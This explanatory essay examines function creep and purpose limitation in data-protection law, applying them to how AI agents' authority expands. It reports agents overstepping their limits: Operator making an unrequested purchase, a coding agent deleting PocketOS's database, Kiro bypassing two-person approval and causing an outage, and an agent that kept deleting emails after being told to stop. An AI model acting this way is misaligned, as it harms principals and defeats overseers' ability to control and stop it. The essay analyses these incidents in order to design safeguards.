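# Function creep and purpose limitation as guards against the expansion of AI authority

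## What do function creep and purpose limitation mean, and what have they to do with AI authority?

Function creep is the gradual expansion of a system beyond the use for which people approved it, in a way that changes what the system is. Suppose an office installs electronic badges so that staff can open the doors, and the badge readers keep a log. After a theft, a manager consults the log. Two years later, the personnel department is using it to see who came in late, and the office has an attendance monitor that nobody planned. Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, gives the everyday meaning as expansion beyond a system's original purposes, and adds a formal definition that depends partly on how hard the change is to perceive. *Function creep and privacy*, a publication of the Dutch justice ministry's research centre, also includes cases in which someone links a system or its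 data to another system with a different function.

Purpose limitation is the rule in data-protection law that whoever obtains data for a stated purpose may not use it for an incompatible one. A dentist who takes a patient's phone number to confirm appointments may not pass it to a toothpaste company. The dentist may probably use it to tell the patient that the practice has moved, since that purpose is compatible, meaning close enough to the original for the law to allow it without fresh authorization. Which purposes are compatible depends on the wording of the law, chiefly the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). In *Data protection and privacy risks*, a chapter of its January 2026 report on AI agents, the UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), explains that organisations have to be open about why they collect personal information, and that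 their plans for it have to match what people can reasonably expect. An employee in the office with the badges could use the rule to object that the company collected the log to run the doors, not to check for lateness.

### Data, capability and authority

When a system expands, the data it holds, its capability (what it is technically able to do) and its authority (what it is allowed to decide or do) can each grow without the others. For example, an AI assistant with access to someone's mailbox holds more data when it starts keeping copies of old messages. It gains capability when its maker connects it to a calendar or gives it a better AI model. It gains authority when the mailbox's owner tells it to send replies instead of just drafting them. That last change may need no new data or software, because the assistant's connection to the mailbox could already send messages.

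Security researchers distinguish between what an AI system can do and what it is authorized to do. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, models authority as rising or falling with the evidence for relying on the system, but never above a ceiling that the person in charge has declared. Learning a new skill does not give the system permission to use it. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, make the same distinction for credentials, the passwords and digital keys that open other services. Holding a valid key does not establish that the right person has authorized a particular use of it.

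Data-protection law governs the use of personal data and limits authority only indirectly. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a journalist asked Operator, an OpenAI system that uses a web browser on a person's behalf, to find cheap eggs in his neighbourhood. It bought a dozen for about $31 and charged his card. Card details are meant for making payments, so it would be a stretch to call this an incompatible use of his data. But Operator made a purchase when he had asked only for a search, and purpose limitation as it stands does little to prevent that. It is an open question whether a similar rule could limit what an AI system may do, rather than what it may know.

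### Principals, grants and agents

Operator is an AI agent, a system that plans and takes actions through software tools, such as sending mail or changing files. Its principal is the person or organization that gives it authority and on whose behalf it acts. The word "principal" comes from the law of agency, which governs people who act for others. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the legal definition, under which the agent acts for the principal and stays subject to the principal's control. Computer scientists often use the word more loosely. Surapani and colleagues apply it to every layer in the chain from the human user, through the company that deploys the agent, the agent itself and any sub-agents, down to the tools. They still treat the human as the source of legitimate authority, and the narrower legal sense is the useful one here.

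A grant is the act or document by which a principal gives authority, including its purpose and limits. An agent may use a purpose-bound grant only for its stated purpose. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, point out that delegation assigns authority and responsibility as well as a task, and so bears on who answers for the result. When people delegate to each other, they leave much of this unstated. Shajari lists supervision, professional obligations, separation of duties and the prospect of losing the job as constraints around a trusted employee's discretion. An employee may also be able and formally permitted to do something but hold back because it would be wrong in the circumstances. Organizations cannot assume that an AI agent will do the same, so they must rely more on the grant to limit what it does.

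The authority granted to an agent is often poorly defined. Zhang and colleagues observe that conventional software draws sharp lines between what a user may and may not do, whereas an agent receives much of its authority in ordinary sentences, which are ambiguous. The agent also receives credentials, which may not match those instructions. In April 2026, a coding agent working for PocketOS, a company whose customers are mostly car rental firms, deleted the company's production database in about nine seconds. It used a token, a kind of digital key, that PocketOS had created only to add and remove web domains. According to heise online's *AI agent deletes data*, the company did not know that the token also carried authority over everything else in its account with the hosting provider, including deletion.

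### Two routes of expansion

An AI system's authority can expand in practice because the system does more than it was authorized to do, or because its principal gradually authorizes more.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate overreach by the agent with an invented user, Emily, who asks her agent to look through her work inbox and suggest which messages she could archive or delete. The agent returns a list, but it has already archived several threads and deleted a handful of emails. Emily finds that nothing important is gone, but each deletion was still an out-of-scope action, meaning one that the principal's grant does not cover, whether or not it does harm. The agents that Zhang and colleagues tested took at least one such action in about a fifth of runs. Wang and colleagues sorted 695 public cases of AI failure and found 261 in which the system went further than its user had asked within a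 single task. In 44 cases, some of which may also be among the 261, permissions that a user had given for one purpose gradually extended to broader activities, which is function creep applied to authority. These counts reflect what people reported, so we cannot use them to tell how common either failure is.

Widening by the principal looks different, because at every step someone entitled to approve it has done so. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user before it runs a command, and users can write standing rules that allow certain commands without asking. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026 nearly half of the active users of the command-line version had written such a rule. Many of the rules were so broad that they effectively let the agent run anything. Users also seem to grant more authority as they gain experience.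 The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an Anthropic study from earlier in 2026 in which new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and more experienced users did so more often.

Each expansion of an assistant's authority can be reasonable. An owner who has read five hundred good drafts has a reason to let the assistant send the next one. Some of the people the ICO consulted expected users to give a system access to more information once it had shown that it worked. The worry is that each step may be justified while nobody ever considers how much the authority has grown in total.

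Some cases fall between the routes. In December 2025 Amazon's coding agent Kiro, assigned to fix a bug, inherited an engineer's elevated access. Wang and colleagues report that this access let it bypass a rule requiring two people to approve changes to live systems, and that it took a cloud service in mainland China offline for roughly 13 hours. Kiro went well beyond fixing a bug, but it used permissions that the company's own arrangements had given it. An agent can also change while its permissions stay the same. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) examines agents that pick up skills and tools after deployment, so that the system using a permission may no longer be the one its owner evaluated.

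*Mind The Gap* (2026), a paper on the law of AI agents, criticizes the ICO's view that an agent can expand its own remit. It argues that an agent's instructions and tools fix its limits, so if the agent reaches data it did not need, a developer failed to restrict its access. The argument has some merit. A key that could only read Emily's mailbox would have prevented every deletion, and a narrower token would have saved the PocketOS database. But restricting access works only when permitted and forbidden actions require different tools. An assistant that may send mail when its owner asks can use the same function to send mail that nobody asked for, and a control that checks only the function cannot tell those messages apart. An action is out of scope if it exceeds what the principal granted, whether or not the agent has purposes of its own.

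The distinction between the routes matters because a guard against one may do nothing against the other. Software that blocks every action outside the grant helps against an overreaching agent, but if the principal rewrites the grant, the software enforces the new version. A company could require its board to approve any increase in an agent's authority, but that would not stop an agent from exceeding the authority it already has, so it would not save Emily's emails.

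Claude Code's newer "auto mode", in which an automated check reviews actions in place of the user, shows how a product can enforce purpose limitation more fully than it prevents function creep. In one session at Anthropic, the agent was setting up read-only access to billing data and tried to use a role with full administrative control, but the check stopped it. The check also sets aside the broadest of the users' standing rules, which helps limit function creep, but those rules stay in the settings file and apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode.

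### Why the question arises now

AI agents now work unsupervised for long stretches, with broad credentials and open-ended goals. Each of these makes it easier for an agent to use authority it was given for one purpose to do something else.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six cybersecurity agencies from five countries wrote together, warns that organisations often grant permissions too broadly at the design stage. In one of its invented scenarios, an organisation tries to reduce friction by giving a purchasing agent wide access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only once, at deployment. Other agents come to rely on it. An attacker who later takes over a minor tool that the agent uses can then alter contracts and approve payments. The agencies advise keeping agents to low-risk tasks and never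 giving them unrestricted access.

Agents also work for longer periods now. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its subscription plans, partly so that users could leave the agent running for hours on large tasks. In October it announced the same default for most of its Claude apps. In Anthropic's tests, the automated check was safer than typical human review, which is relevant to who should do the checking. But an agent working overnight still takes many actions between human checks.

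Open-ended goals cause a more basic difficulty, because a purpose limit works only if the purpose is specific. An instruction to tidy up the customer records could cover correcting typing errors, merging duplicate entries or deleting everyone who has not bought anything for a year. One of the new risks of agents, according to the ICO's *Tech futures*, is that organisations will set purposes too broadly in order to allow for whatever a general-purpose agent might do. Such a purpose excludes almost nothing, so an agent could keep to it while its authority grew.

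### Two tests for a guard

Any guard against this kind of expansion, whether a law, software or an office procedure, must detect small extensions, and someone must be able and willing to refuse them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly ties trustworthy delegation to actions that remain in scope and to authorised people who can constrain that scope.

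Function creep is hard to detect because small extensions tend to be harmless when they happen. Many safety tests for agents check for damage, and Zhang and colleagues note that such a test would score behaviour like that of Emily's agent as safe. Function creep is even harder to spot when the principal widens the agent's permissions. A reviewer who compares each new request with last month's permissions will find little to object to, even if the permissions have grown far beyond those of the first month. The reviewer has to compare each request with the original purpose, which somebody must have written down precisely enough to allow the comparison.

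Refusal can fail because people are unable to act on it. The incident at PocketOS took nine seconds, too little time for anyone to object. Wang and colleagues also describe a director of AI alignment at Meta who watched an agent start deleting her inbox. She repeatedly told it to stop from her phone, but it kept going. By the time she reached her computer and shut the program down, it had deleted more than 200 emails.

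People may also approve expansions of authority that they could refuse. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) predicts that if users must approve each extension of an agent's authority, they will tend to approve broad increases to get on with the work. Anthropic's figures fit this prediction, since users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests. Most of those requests probably concern routine commands, so the number alone does not prove carelessness. But when Claude Code presents a whole plan for approval, users reject it 39% of the time. Their willingness to refuse seems to depend a good deal on what the agent asks them to approve, and perhaps on how often it asks.

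## How does a system come to do more than it was approved for?

Koops formally defines function creep as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable" change in the "proper activity" of a data-processing system.

A system's "proper activity" is what it is supposed to do, which may be much less than what it can do. The badge readers in the office could always have shown who came in late, but their proper activity was to open doors. This part of the definition assumes somebody has settled what the system is for. People may disagree about that, and the personnel department might insist the badges were always a way of managing staff.

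"Transformative" distinguishes a change in kind from growth. The company's door system gets bigger if readers are fitted to ten more doors, but it becomes a different system once the company uses it to check attendance, even if it buys no new equipment.

A change can happen "imperceptibly" without being secret. Staff may know about every step but not notice that the steps have added up to something new. For Koops, the problem is that people do not sufficiently acknowledge the change as transformative, so they never have the discussion it requires. That is also why the change is "contestable". It may turn out to be good, but those affected can fairly demand a debate about it.

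The definition covers only data-processing systems. An AI agent is one, but Koops was writing about technology regulation and data governance, and an agent can buy eggs and delete files.

### Creep, innovation and argument

Systems often gain new uses without anyone objecting. When manufacturers put cameras in phones, they advertised the fact, and buyers knew they were getting a new kind of device. Koops distinguishes creep from innovation partly by whether the change is acknowledged in this way. On that view, the office could introduce attendance monitoring without creep if it announced the plan, consulted the staff and rewrote its policy. Staff could still object that the monitoring was intrusive, but that would be a separate complaint from function creep.

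Nobody can identify function creep by inspecting the software alone, because the same attendance program could be creep in one office and innovation in another. An investigator has to find out what people approved and what they thought they were approving.

"Function creep" is also a term of disapproval, and Koops uses argumentation theory to explain what people do with it. Someone who calls a change function creep claims that an apparently smooth series of extensions contains a change in kind, and calls for a debate about it. An opponent can reply that the new use is the old activity, or that the debate has already taken place. Saying that the latest step was small does not answer the critic, whose complaint is that small steps have hidden a large change. But the label does not prove that the change is harmful. Koops observes that hundreds of publications a year use the term critically,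 while few examine what is wrong with function creep.

### Five mechanisms

Koops relates function creep to several older ideas about how technology and policy change. These ideas describe different mechanisms, several of which can affect the same system.

*Autonomous Technology* (Winner, 1977) describes **reverse adaptation**, in which people adjust their goals to suit the tools they already have, instead of choosing a goal and then looking for a tool. One of the book's examples is NASA, which had an enormous organization after the moon landings and needed something for it to do. It proposed a space shuttle, missions to Mars and Venus, and colonies in space. In Winner's view, the underlying argument was always that the aerospace "team" must stay together. Standardized school tests had a similar effect on a smaller scale. A machine could mark only multiple-choice answers, and Winner reports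 a worry that pupils' writing was getting worse because the tests did not measure it.

Winner argues that a large system's original purpose can become an obstacle to its growth, which gives the people who run it a reason to change the purpose. They may also lobby their regulators, stimulate demand for what they supply or publicize a shortage that only expansion can cure. Winner supports this with examples and explicitly leaves testing it to others, so reverse adaptation is better treated as a pattern to look for than as a law. The pattern is easy to imagine with AI agents, since a firm that has paid for one to schedule repairs and finds it idle for half the day will probably ask what else it could do.

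**Incremental policy-making.** Governments and companies usually amend a policy rather than redesign it, and each time they debate only the amendment. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), a paper on a national identity system for AI agents in China, warns that the power to trace anonymous agents could expand this way. An authority allowed to trace them for serious crimes could later do so for administrative offences and civil disputes, and eventually as routine surveillance. Requiring a legal order would help only while the list of acceptable orders stayed short. The paper concludes that no technical protocol can solve this, and suggests relying instead on institutions that could detect and reverse the creep.

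**Ratchet effects.** A system's access can be easier to widen than to narrow. In the cybersecurity agencies' invented scenario, other agents came to rely on a purchasing agent with wide access to company systems. Widening that access a little more would take almost no effort, but anyone who wanted to narrow it would first have to find and repair whatever depended on it.

Through spillover, a decision in one policy field can change what happens in another, as when the EU opened Eurodac, its database of asylum seekers' fingerprints, to the police. Techniques spill over too. Carrigan (2015), in *the irresistible temptation for algorithmic function creep*, quotes Mark Andrejevic's book *Infoglut* on how little marketing differs from counter-terrorism for a statistician. The methods that assess credit risk or predict which customers will change phone company can also help to search for terrorists.

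A slippery-slope argument predicts that an acceptable step will lead to unacceptable ones, and it is only as strong as its explanation of why. If a tenant objects to a camera in the lobby only because cameras in the corridors will follow, the argument is weak. It is stronger if the landlord is also laying cable on every floor and hiring someone to watch the screens, because corridor cameras will then be cheap to add. Precedent can also make later steps more likely, by making each extension look like something people have already accepted.

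### Does technology spread by itself?

Scholars disagree about how much of this the technology causes. In *Reassembling surveillance creep*, Bøge and Lauritsen (2017) describe a common view, associated with Winner and Jacques Ellul, that surveillance technologies spread automatically and reshape society to fit their own logic. Andrejevic comes close to this view in calling function creep "all but irresistible" once databases can serve so many purposes. Winner fits it less well. Winner's book does describe technical systems as cut off from their original ends, but it also compares technology to a car that still has someone at the wheel, though the relationship between car and driver has become problematic.

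Other researchers put more emphasis on users and politics. *It all happened so slowly* (Dahl and Sætnan, 2009) examines Norway's forensic DNA database, which the country had expanded considerably the year before. According to Bøge and Lauritsen's summary, the paper attributes creep to inventive users, technologies that people can interpret in more than one way, and moral attitudes that shift once a technology is in place.

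Bøge and Lauritsen think even this leaves something out. They argue that creep happens only when somebody brings laws, technologies and people into a new arrangement, which can be hard work. Their main evidence is the Danish police DNA database, which began in 2000 as a tool for investigating a short list of serious crimes such as homicide, sexual assault and arson. Burglary had never come up in six years of political debate, yet the first matches, in January 2001, involved burglars.

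The reason was a local initiative on the island of Bornholm, where the police were struggling with a wave of burglaries. Older DNA analysis needed visible amounts of blood or semen, but a new technique could work with the saliva on cigarette butts and soft-drink bottles, which burglars often left behind. The police could not legally register identified burglars in the database, but they could store unidentified profiles from any crime scene. So they stored the traces, took blood from people charged with burglary, and compared the samples with the database without adding them to it. One suspect matched four stored traces and eventually faced 44 counts of burglary and theft.

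Most other districts copied the method, and the Copenhagen police adapted it to catch cannabis dealers. By 2004 the database held more unidentified profiles from burglaries than all other profiles combined. In 2005 parliament changed the law to let the police register burglars and dealers too, approving a use that had already been routine for years.

An attempt to link the police DNA databases of EU countries went less smoothly. Seven governments agreed on the plan in 2005, and the network was due by August 2011. But some countries had no database, and some governments could not win a majority to change their laws. The national profiles overlapped only in part, which risked false matches, and many of the software systems were incompatible. In 2017 Denmark was still not fully connected. This is weaker evidence about creep than the Bornholm case, because the governments negotiated the network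 openly, which by Koops's standard makes it closer to innovation. But it counts against the idea that surveillance spreads wherever nobody resists, because the project stalled even though governments were pushing for it.

The Bornholm case supports a mixed explanation, because the police needed the new technique, the gap in the law and a reason to combine them. This is fairly encouraging for anyone designing a guard, since closing the legal gap would have stopped the practice whatever the laboratory could do. An AI agent's role may expand with much less arranging. If an agent already reads a company's invoices and can write, an employee can have it draft contracts just by asking.

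### Is creep the exception?

Kornweitz argues in *Change as a trace of dominant norms* that function creep is part of how algorithmic systems normally work. Developers build these systems so that customers can repurpose them. Face recognition, for example, is valuable partly because shops, employers and police can all use it. In Kornweitz's view, treating each new use as an anomaly implies a degree of control that nobody has and draws attention away from who defined the original purpose.

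Kornweitz's main example is SCOPE, a World Food Programme database that holds biometric data about people who receive food aid. The programme announced that it would work with Palantir, a US data-analytics company with links to intelligence agencies, to improve its logistics. Red Crescent workers in Syria then feared that the Assad government would suspect them of supplying data to the Americans and would retaliate. According to the programme, Palantir had no access to the personal data. The processing had not changed, so a purpose limit would not have forbidden anything, but the possibility of a new use had still put the workers at risk.

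Kornweitz is also sceptical about building purpose limits into software. The legal scholars Stefano Fantin and Plixavra Vogiatzoglou had proposed that police AI should pause when a use might be incompatible with its purpose and wait for a person to clear it. But a pause can also hurt people, such as someone waiting for a document that an office won't issue until the system finishes. And some repurposing is valuable. Kornweitz cites researchers who compared a medical algorithm's risk scores for patients of different races, although race was not among its inputs. They found that it rated Black patients as healthier than equally sick white patients because it used past spending as a measure of need.

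The Syrian case is a poor basis for redefining function creep. If a use that people merely fear counts as function creep, nearly every system already qualifies, and the term no longer helps anyone decide what to refuse. The workers' danger was real, but a better remedy would have been to ask them before announcing the partnership. Kornweitz's general point is stronger, particularly for general-purpose AI, which companies sell on the promise that it can take on new tasks. If repurposing is normal, an organization has to compare a system's use with its purpose routinely, not only when there are signs of trouble.

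### Sweden, 1973 to 2019

Swedish surveillance law shows how a limit can hold for decades and then fail. *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks* (Naarttijärvi 2022, Verfassungsblog) traces this history from a 1973 act on foreigners whom the authorities believed to belong to terrorist organizations. For those who could not be deported because they would be in danger abroad, the act allowed preventive surveillance while they stayed in Sweden, including telephone tapping with a court order. It usually applied to no more than three people a year. Legislators acknowledged that it departed from established legal safeguards and accepted it only because it covered so few people.

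After the murder of prime minister Olof Palme in 1986, a parliamentary committee considered extending the act to Swedish citizens and other foreigners. It refused, writing that "to make further exceptions is out of the question." A second inquiry reached a similar conclusion the following year, even though it noted that terrorist acts were at least as frequent as before.

The limit gave way after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the later bombings in Madrid and London. A 2007 law gave the Swedish Security Service wider powers of preventive surveillance against terrorism and certain other crimes against national security. The government defended the law by citing the rules for foreigners awaiting deportation as a precedent. Naarttijärvi calls this cherry-picking, because earlier legislators had accepted those rules as a narrow exception.

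In 2012 another law gave law enforcement agencies access to stored communications metadata, the records of who contacted whom and where their devices had been. The agencies could get this information without suspecting anyone in particular, as long as it could be of "particular importance" in preventing, deterring or detecting crimes that could carry two years in prison or more. They could also authorize their own requests until 2019, when that power moved to prosecutors after a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice. Naarttijärvi doubts that prosecutors are independent enough to satisfy the judgment. Further extensions to combat organized crime were under consideration in 2022.

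Parliament passed each law openly, and the government published its reasons. But if the Swedish history is function creep in Koops's sense, the transformation itself went unacknowledged, because the government presented each step after the first as unexceptional. The refusals of the 1980s also show that the expansion was not inevitable. The 1973 exception stayed narrow for more than thirty years, until a series of attacks changed what politicians considered acceptable.

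Naarttijärvi also describes safeguard rollback, in which a power's purpose stays largely the same while the checks on it weaken. Typically, legislators accept a power because it comes with strict limits, and later someone argues that those limits make it ineffective.

The 2007 law originally required "particular reasons to assume" that a specific person would commit certain serious crimes. An evaluation found this too hard to meet. Evidence about future crimes was scarce, and any that existed would usually justify an ordinary criminal investigation. In 2015 the threshold dropped to a "significant risk". For someone who belonged to or supported an organization that posed such a risk, the law required only that the person might be likely to help.

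Signals intelligence expanded in a similar way. In 2008 Sweden's defence radio establishment (FRA) received the power to collect communications from cables crossing the border. After fierce public opposition, the government separated military intelligence from law enforcement. The police and the Security Service could receive relevant reports but could not direct the collection. In 2013 the Security Service and a national police department gained the power to direct it, on condition that police agencies received nothing related to ongoing criminal investigations. The government later decided that this condition was impractical, because the FRA would have to stop reporting on a planned attack as soon as the police had enough evidence to open an investigation. In 2019 it replaced the condition with a rule that the police and the Security Service could not use the intelligence in criminal investigations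 and should not normally pass it to the investigators.

Naarttijärvi treats all of this as a rollback of safeguards, but the 2013 change also expanded who could direct the surveillance and arguably what it was for, so the categories overlap in practice.

### Depth, scope and safeguards in an AI agent

Naarttijärvi concludes that surveillance powers grow in three directions: depth, scope and the weakening of safeguards. Depth is how much a power reveals about each person, and it can increase without any change in the law. In the 1960s, telephone metadata meant the numbers someone had called from a landline. It now includes a mobile phone's minute-to-minute movements. Yet Swedish legislators kept repeating, almost word for word, that metadata was much less sensitive than the content of calls, until judgments of the EU's Court of Justice forced them to reconsider. Most discussions of function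 creep concern scope, which is the range of people and matters that a power covers.

An AI agent's authority can grow in the same directions. A furniture shop, for example, might have an agent settle refund claims for damaged goods. The agent is allowed to read the order database and issue refunds, and a staff member approves each payment.

The system's authority grows when the shop installs a better AI model. The old model looked up one order at a time, while the new one, with the same database access, can compare a customer's claim with thousands of others and estimate who would settle for half the money. Nobody has changed the permission to read the database, but it now allows much more than it did when the shop gave it.

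The scope widens when the agent starts handling complaints about late deliveries, then cancelling orders, and then closing the accounts of customers who complain too often. The safeguards weaken when the shop stops approving each refund and reviews only those above £100, then only a weekly sample.

A rule that the agent may act only to settle claims for damaged goods directly addresses the growth in scope. The rule plainly excludes closing an account. Late deliveries are harder to judge, because the shop could argue that they are close enough to the original purpose, but the rule at least raises the question of whether they are covered.

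The same rule does much less to limit depth, because the more powerful model is still settling claims for damaged goods. A precisely worded purpose, such as paying customers what they are owed, might exclude estimating which customers would accept less. But it would not require anyone to reconsider the database access when the model improved.

A purpose rule does nothing about the weakened safeguards. A £90 refund that nobody checked serves the same purpose as one that staff approved, so the rule would allow both. Yet the manager may have let the agent handle money only because of those approvals, just as the separation from police work helped the Swedish government defend the cable law. If people accepted a power because of its safeguards, removing those safeguards undermines the original approval even though the purpose is the same.

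Some safeguards should be removed. The Swedish government had a problem if intelligence about an attack had to stop when the police opened an investigation. Anthropic's tests of Claude Code's auto mode suggest that replacing human approval need not weaken a check. The shop would have to find out what its staff had been catching and whether the weekly sample would catch it too.

A system can change direction even when its scope and safeguards stay fixed. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026), which examines how support and control converge in welfare systems, argues that function creep does not explain cases in which a system keeps the same overall role but shifts towards one way of performing it. The refund agent could similarly shift from paying valid claims quickly to searching for reasons to reject them, while still settling claims for damaged goods. The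 paper proposes comparing a system's state at successive points in time. The shop could, for example, track the share of claims the agent refuses each month.

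## What does data-protection law require when a purpose changes?

The current European rule, Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR, requires organizations to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and forbids them from further processing the data in a way that is incompatible with those purposes. European lawyers and judges have spent decades working out when a new use of information departs too far from the old one.

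The second half of the principle forbids only incompatible uses, so it allows some changes of purpose. The Article 29 Working Party (2013), then the joint advisory body of Europe's data-protection authorities, described the principle as a balance. People need to be able to predict what will happen to their data, but data an organization already holds may be useful for something nobody thought of at the start.

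Much of the rest of the GDPR depends on the purpose too. Thomas Helbing, a German data-protection lawyer, points out that without a specified purpose, nobody can assess whether the processing is necessary or has a legal basis. For example, a clinic may need a patient's date of birth to prescribe a drug, but probably not to send a newsletter.

### Where the rule came from

In 1973 a committee advising the US government on computerized records proposed fair-information principles. One was that people should be able to stop an organization from using their information for a new purpose without their consent. The Privacy Act of 1974 applied a version of this to federal agencies, with an exception for "routine" disclosures compatible with the original purpose.

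The OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, issued privacy guidelines in 1980 with the same structure as today's rule. Under these guidelines, organizations should specify their purposes no later than when they collect the data, and limit later uses to those purposes or to others "not incompatible" with them. The guidelines made exceptions for consent and for legal authority, and the GDPR keeps both.

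Germany's Federal Constitutional Court gave purpose limitation a constitutional basis in 1983. The law for a planned statistical census also let local authorities use the returns to correct their registers of residents, and the court struck down that second use. It held that people have a right to "informational self-determination", meaning that they can in principle decide how others use their personal data. It also observed that no data is trivial under automatic processing, because a harmless detail can become revealing when combined with others. A legislature that compels people to hand over information must therefore define precisely what the information is for.

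The EU wrote purpose limitation into its 1995 data-protection directive, and later into its Charter of Fundamental Rights and the GDPR.

### How specific must a purpose be?

The fullest guidance on both halves of the rule is still the Article 29 Working Party's *Opinion 03/2013 on purpose limitation* (2013). It is not binding and it interprets the 1995 directive, but the GDPR kept the directive's wording almost unchanged. Conaty's *Subjects' data and GDPR* (2022) found little newer guidance on judging compatibility and suggested that the older material might still apply.

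According to the opinion, a purpose is specific if its description is detailed enough to show which kinds of processing it does and does not include. "Marketing", "IT-security" and "future research" usually fail this standard without more detail. WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog, recommends breaking general purposes into sub-purposes. For example, a clinic could replace "patient communications" with "confirming appointments by text message" and "sending test results". The amount of detail needed depends on the context. A village shop that keeps addresses for deliveries can be briefer than a company that combines shopping records with browsing histories.

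A purpose is explicit if the organization states it openly, in words that its staff, its customers and the regulator would all understand in the same way. To be legitimate, the purpose must also comply with other law, so an employer cannot make unlawful discrimination legitimate by describing it clearly in a privacy notice.

Organizations have a reason to describe their purposes broadly, because a use that falls within the original description is not subject to the compatibility test. The test therefore limits new uses only to the extent that the original purpose is specific. Helbing adds that the organization must specify the purpose no later than when processing begins, so it cannot gather data first and decide later how to use it. An instruction to tidy up the customer records would probably be too vague to count as a specified purpose.

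One of the opinion's examples closely resembles the office with the electronic badges. A company puts a camera at its entrance, with a sign saying it is there for security. The recordings show that the receptionist often leaves her desk to smoke and chat, and the company wants to use them against her. The Working Party considered this use incompatible with the original purpose, because checking an employee's performance is different from keeping out intruders and the sign gave her no reason to expect it.

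### The five factors

Article 6(4) of the GDPR lists five factors for judging whether a new purpose is compatible with the original one. Suppose a clinic records each patient's name and phone number, the date and department of every appointment, and whether the patient turned up, all to book and run appointments. Too many patients miss their appointments, so the manager proposes using software to predict who will not attend and booking a second patient into the same slot.

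The clinic must first consider any link between the original purpose and the new one. Here the link is close, because both purposes concern running appointments. The link would be much weaker if the clinic wanted to sell its attendance records to an insurer.

The next factor is the context in which the clinic collected the data, especially its relationship with the patients. They gave their details to get treatment and could hardly have refused. Few would expect the clinic to use those details to score their reliability, though most would expect a reminder the day before an appointment. The Working Party advised organizations to look beyond the wording of their notices and ask what a reasonable person in the patient's position would have expected.

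The third factor is the nature of the data. The GDPR gives health data special protection, and a department's name alone can reveal a pregnancy or a psychiatric illness. To use such data, the clinic must also meet one of the conditions in Article 9, whatever the result of the compatibility test.

The clinic then has to think about the possible consequences for patients. If it used the predictions only to send extra reminders, the worst result of a mistake would be an unnecessary text message. With double-booking, a patient who does turn up may wait an hour or go home untreated. People who are ill, work shifts or lack transport probably miss more appointments, so this burden would tend to fall on those who already find it hard to see a doctor.

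Finally, the clinic considers safeguards such as encryption or pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes). It could remove the department from the records, develop the software on coded data and let patients opt out. These measures would reduce the risk of a leak, but they would do little for a patient sent home because of a wrong prediction, since the clinic has to link the prediction to a real person to use it.

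Extra reminders would probably be compatible with the original purpose, while double-booking probably would not. Reasonable lawyers could disagree, because Article 6(4) assigns no weights to its factors and allows the clinic to consider other factors. The clinic also makes the first assessment itself, although it may want a particular answer. It must tell the patients about the new purpose before going ahead.

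It is less clear whether the clinic needs a separate legal basis once it finds the new purpose compatible. PANELFIT's *Related articles and recitals*, part of a set of guidelines from an EU-funded project, explains that under Recital 50 of the GDPR, a compatible purpose needs no legal basis beyond the one that allowed the collection. Thomas Helbing's *Change of Purpose (Article 6(4) GDPR)*, however, stresses that Article 6(4) only tests compatibility and does not itself make processing lawful. A cautious clinic would check both that the new purpose is compatible and that the processing has a legal basis.

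### Comparing with the first purpose

Under Article 6(4), an organization compares the new purpose with the one for which it initially collected the data, even if it has since used the data for other purposes. This is the part of the rule that helps most against function creep.

Suppose the clinic starts with reminders. In the second year, it uses attendance records to predict who needs an extra one. In the third, it gives patients with good scores first choice of appointment times, and in the fourth, it stops accepting bookings from those with the worst scores. Each practice closely resembles the one before, but the last is plainly far from the original purpose, because patients gave their details to book appointments and the clinic now uses that data to refuse them.

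Comparing a new purpose with the initial one protects existing patients' data better than it limits the system. Someone who registers in the third year may receive a privacy notice that lists attendance scoring as one of the clinic's purposes. Scoring is then part of the initial purpose for that patient, so the compatibility test does not apply to it, though the clinic must still show that the scoring is necessary and lawful. As new patients replace old ones, the original limit covers fewer records, even if the clinic has never broken the rule. A rule that limited the system itself would need to compare new uses with the clinic's first purpose for every patient.

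### The *Digi* ruling

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) applied the test in October 2022, in a case about Digi, one of Hungary's main internet and television providers. After a technical fault in April 2018, Digi copied the data of many of its customers into a separate database to run tests and correct errors, then forgot to delete the copy. In September 2019 an ethical hacker got into the database, which held data about some 322,000 people, and told the company. Digi fixed the flaw and reported the breach, and the Hungarian data-protection authority fined it 100 million forints.

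In *Digi Távközlési és Szolgáltató Kft. v Nemzeti Adatvédelmi és Információszabadság Hatóság*, a Budapest court asked the CJEU whether keeping a second copy of data in a test database was consistent with purpose limitation. The CJEU treated creating the database as further processing, so Digi could not assume that this was lawful just because it had collected the data lawfully. It held that purpose limitation does not prohibit such a database if its purpose is compatible with the specific purposes of the initial collection. National courts must decide whether the purposes are compatible using the factors in Article 6(4) and all the circumstances of the case.

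The CJEU explained that the factors reflect the need for a "concrete, logical and sufficiently close link" between the purposes, and that the new use should not depart from what customers could legitimately expect. Digi had collected the data to enter into and carry out subscription contracts. Correcting errors in the customer database had a concrete link to that purpose, because the errors could affect the service customers were paying for. The judges left the final decision to the Budapest court but strongly hinted that the testing was compatible.

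The ruling was less favorable to Digi on a related principle, storage limitation, which bars an organization from keeping data in identifiable form for longer than its purpose requires. The CJEU held that the company could not keep the test database once it had finished the tests and corrected the errors. A compatible purpose allows an organization to keep the data only until that purpose is fulfilled.

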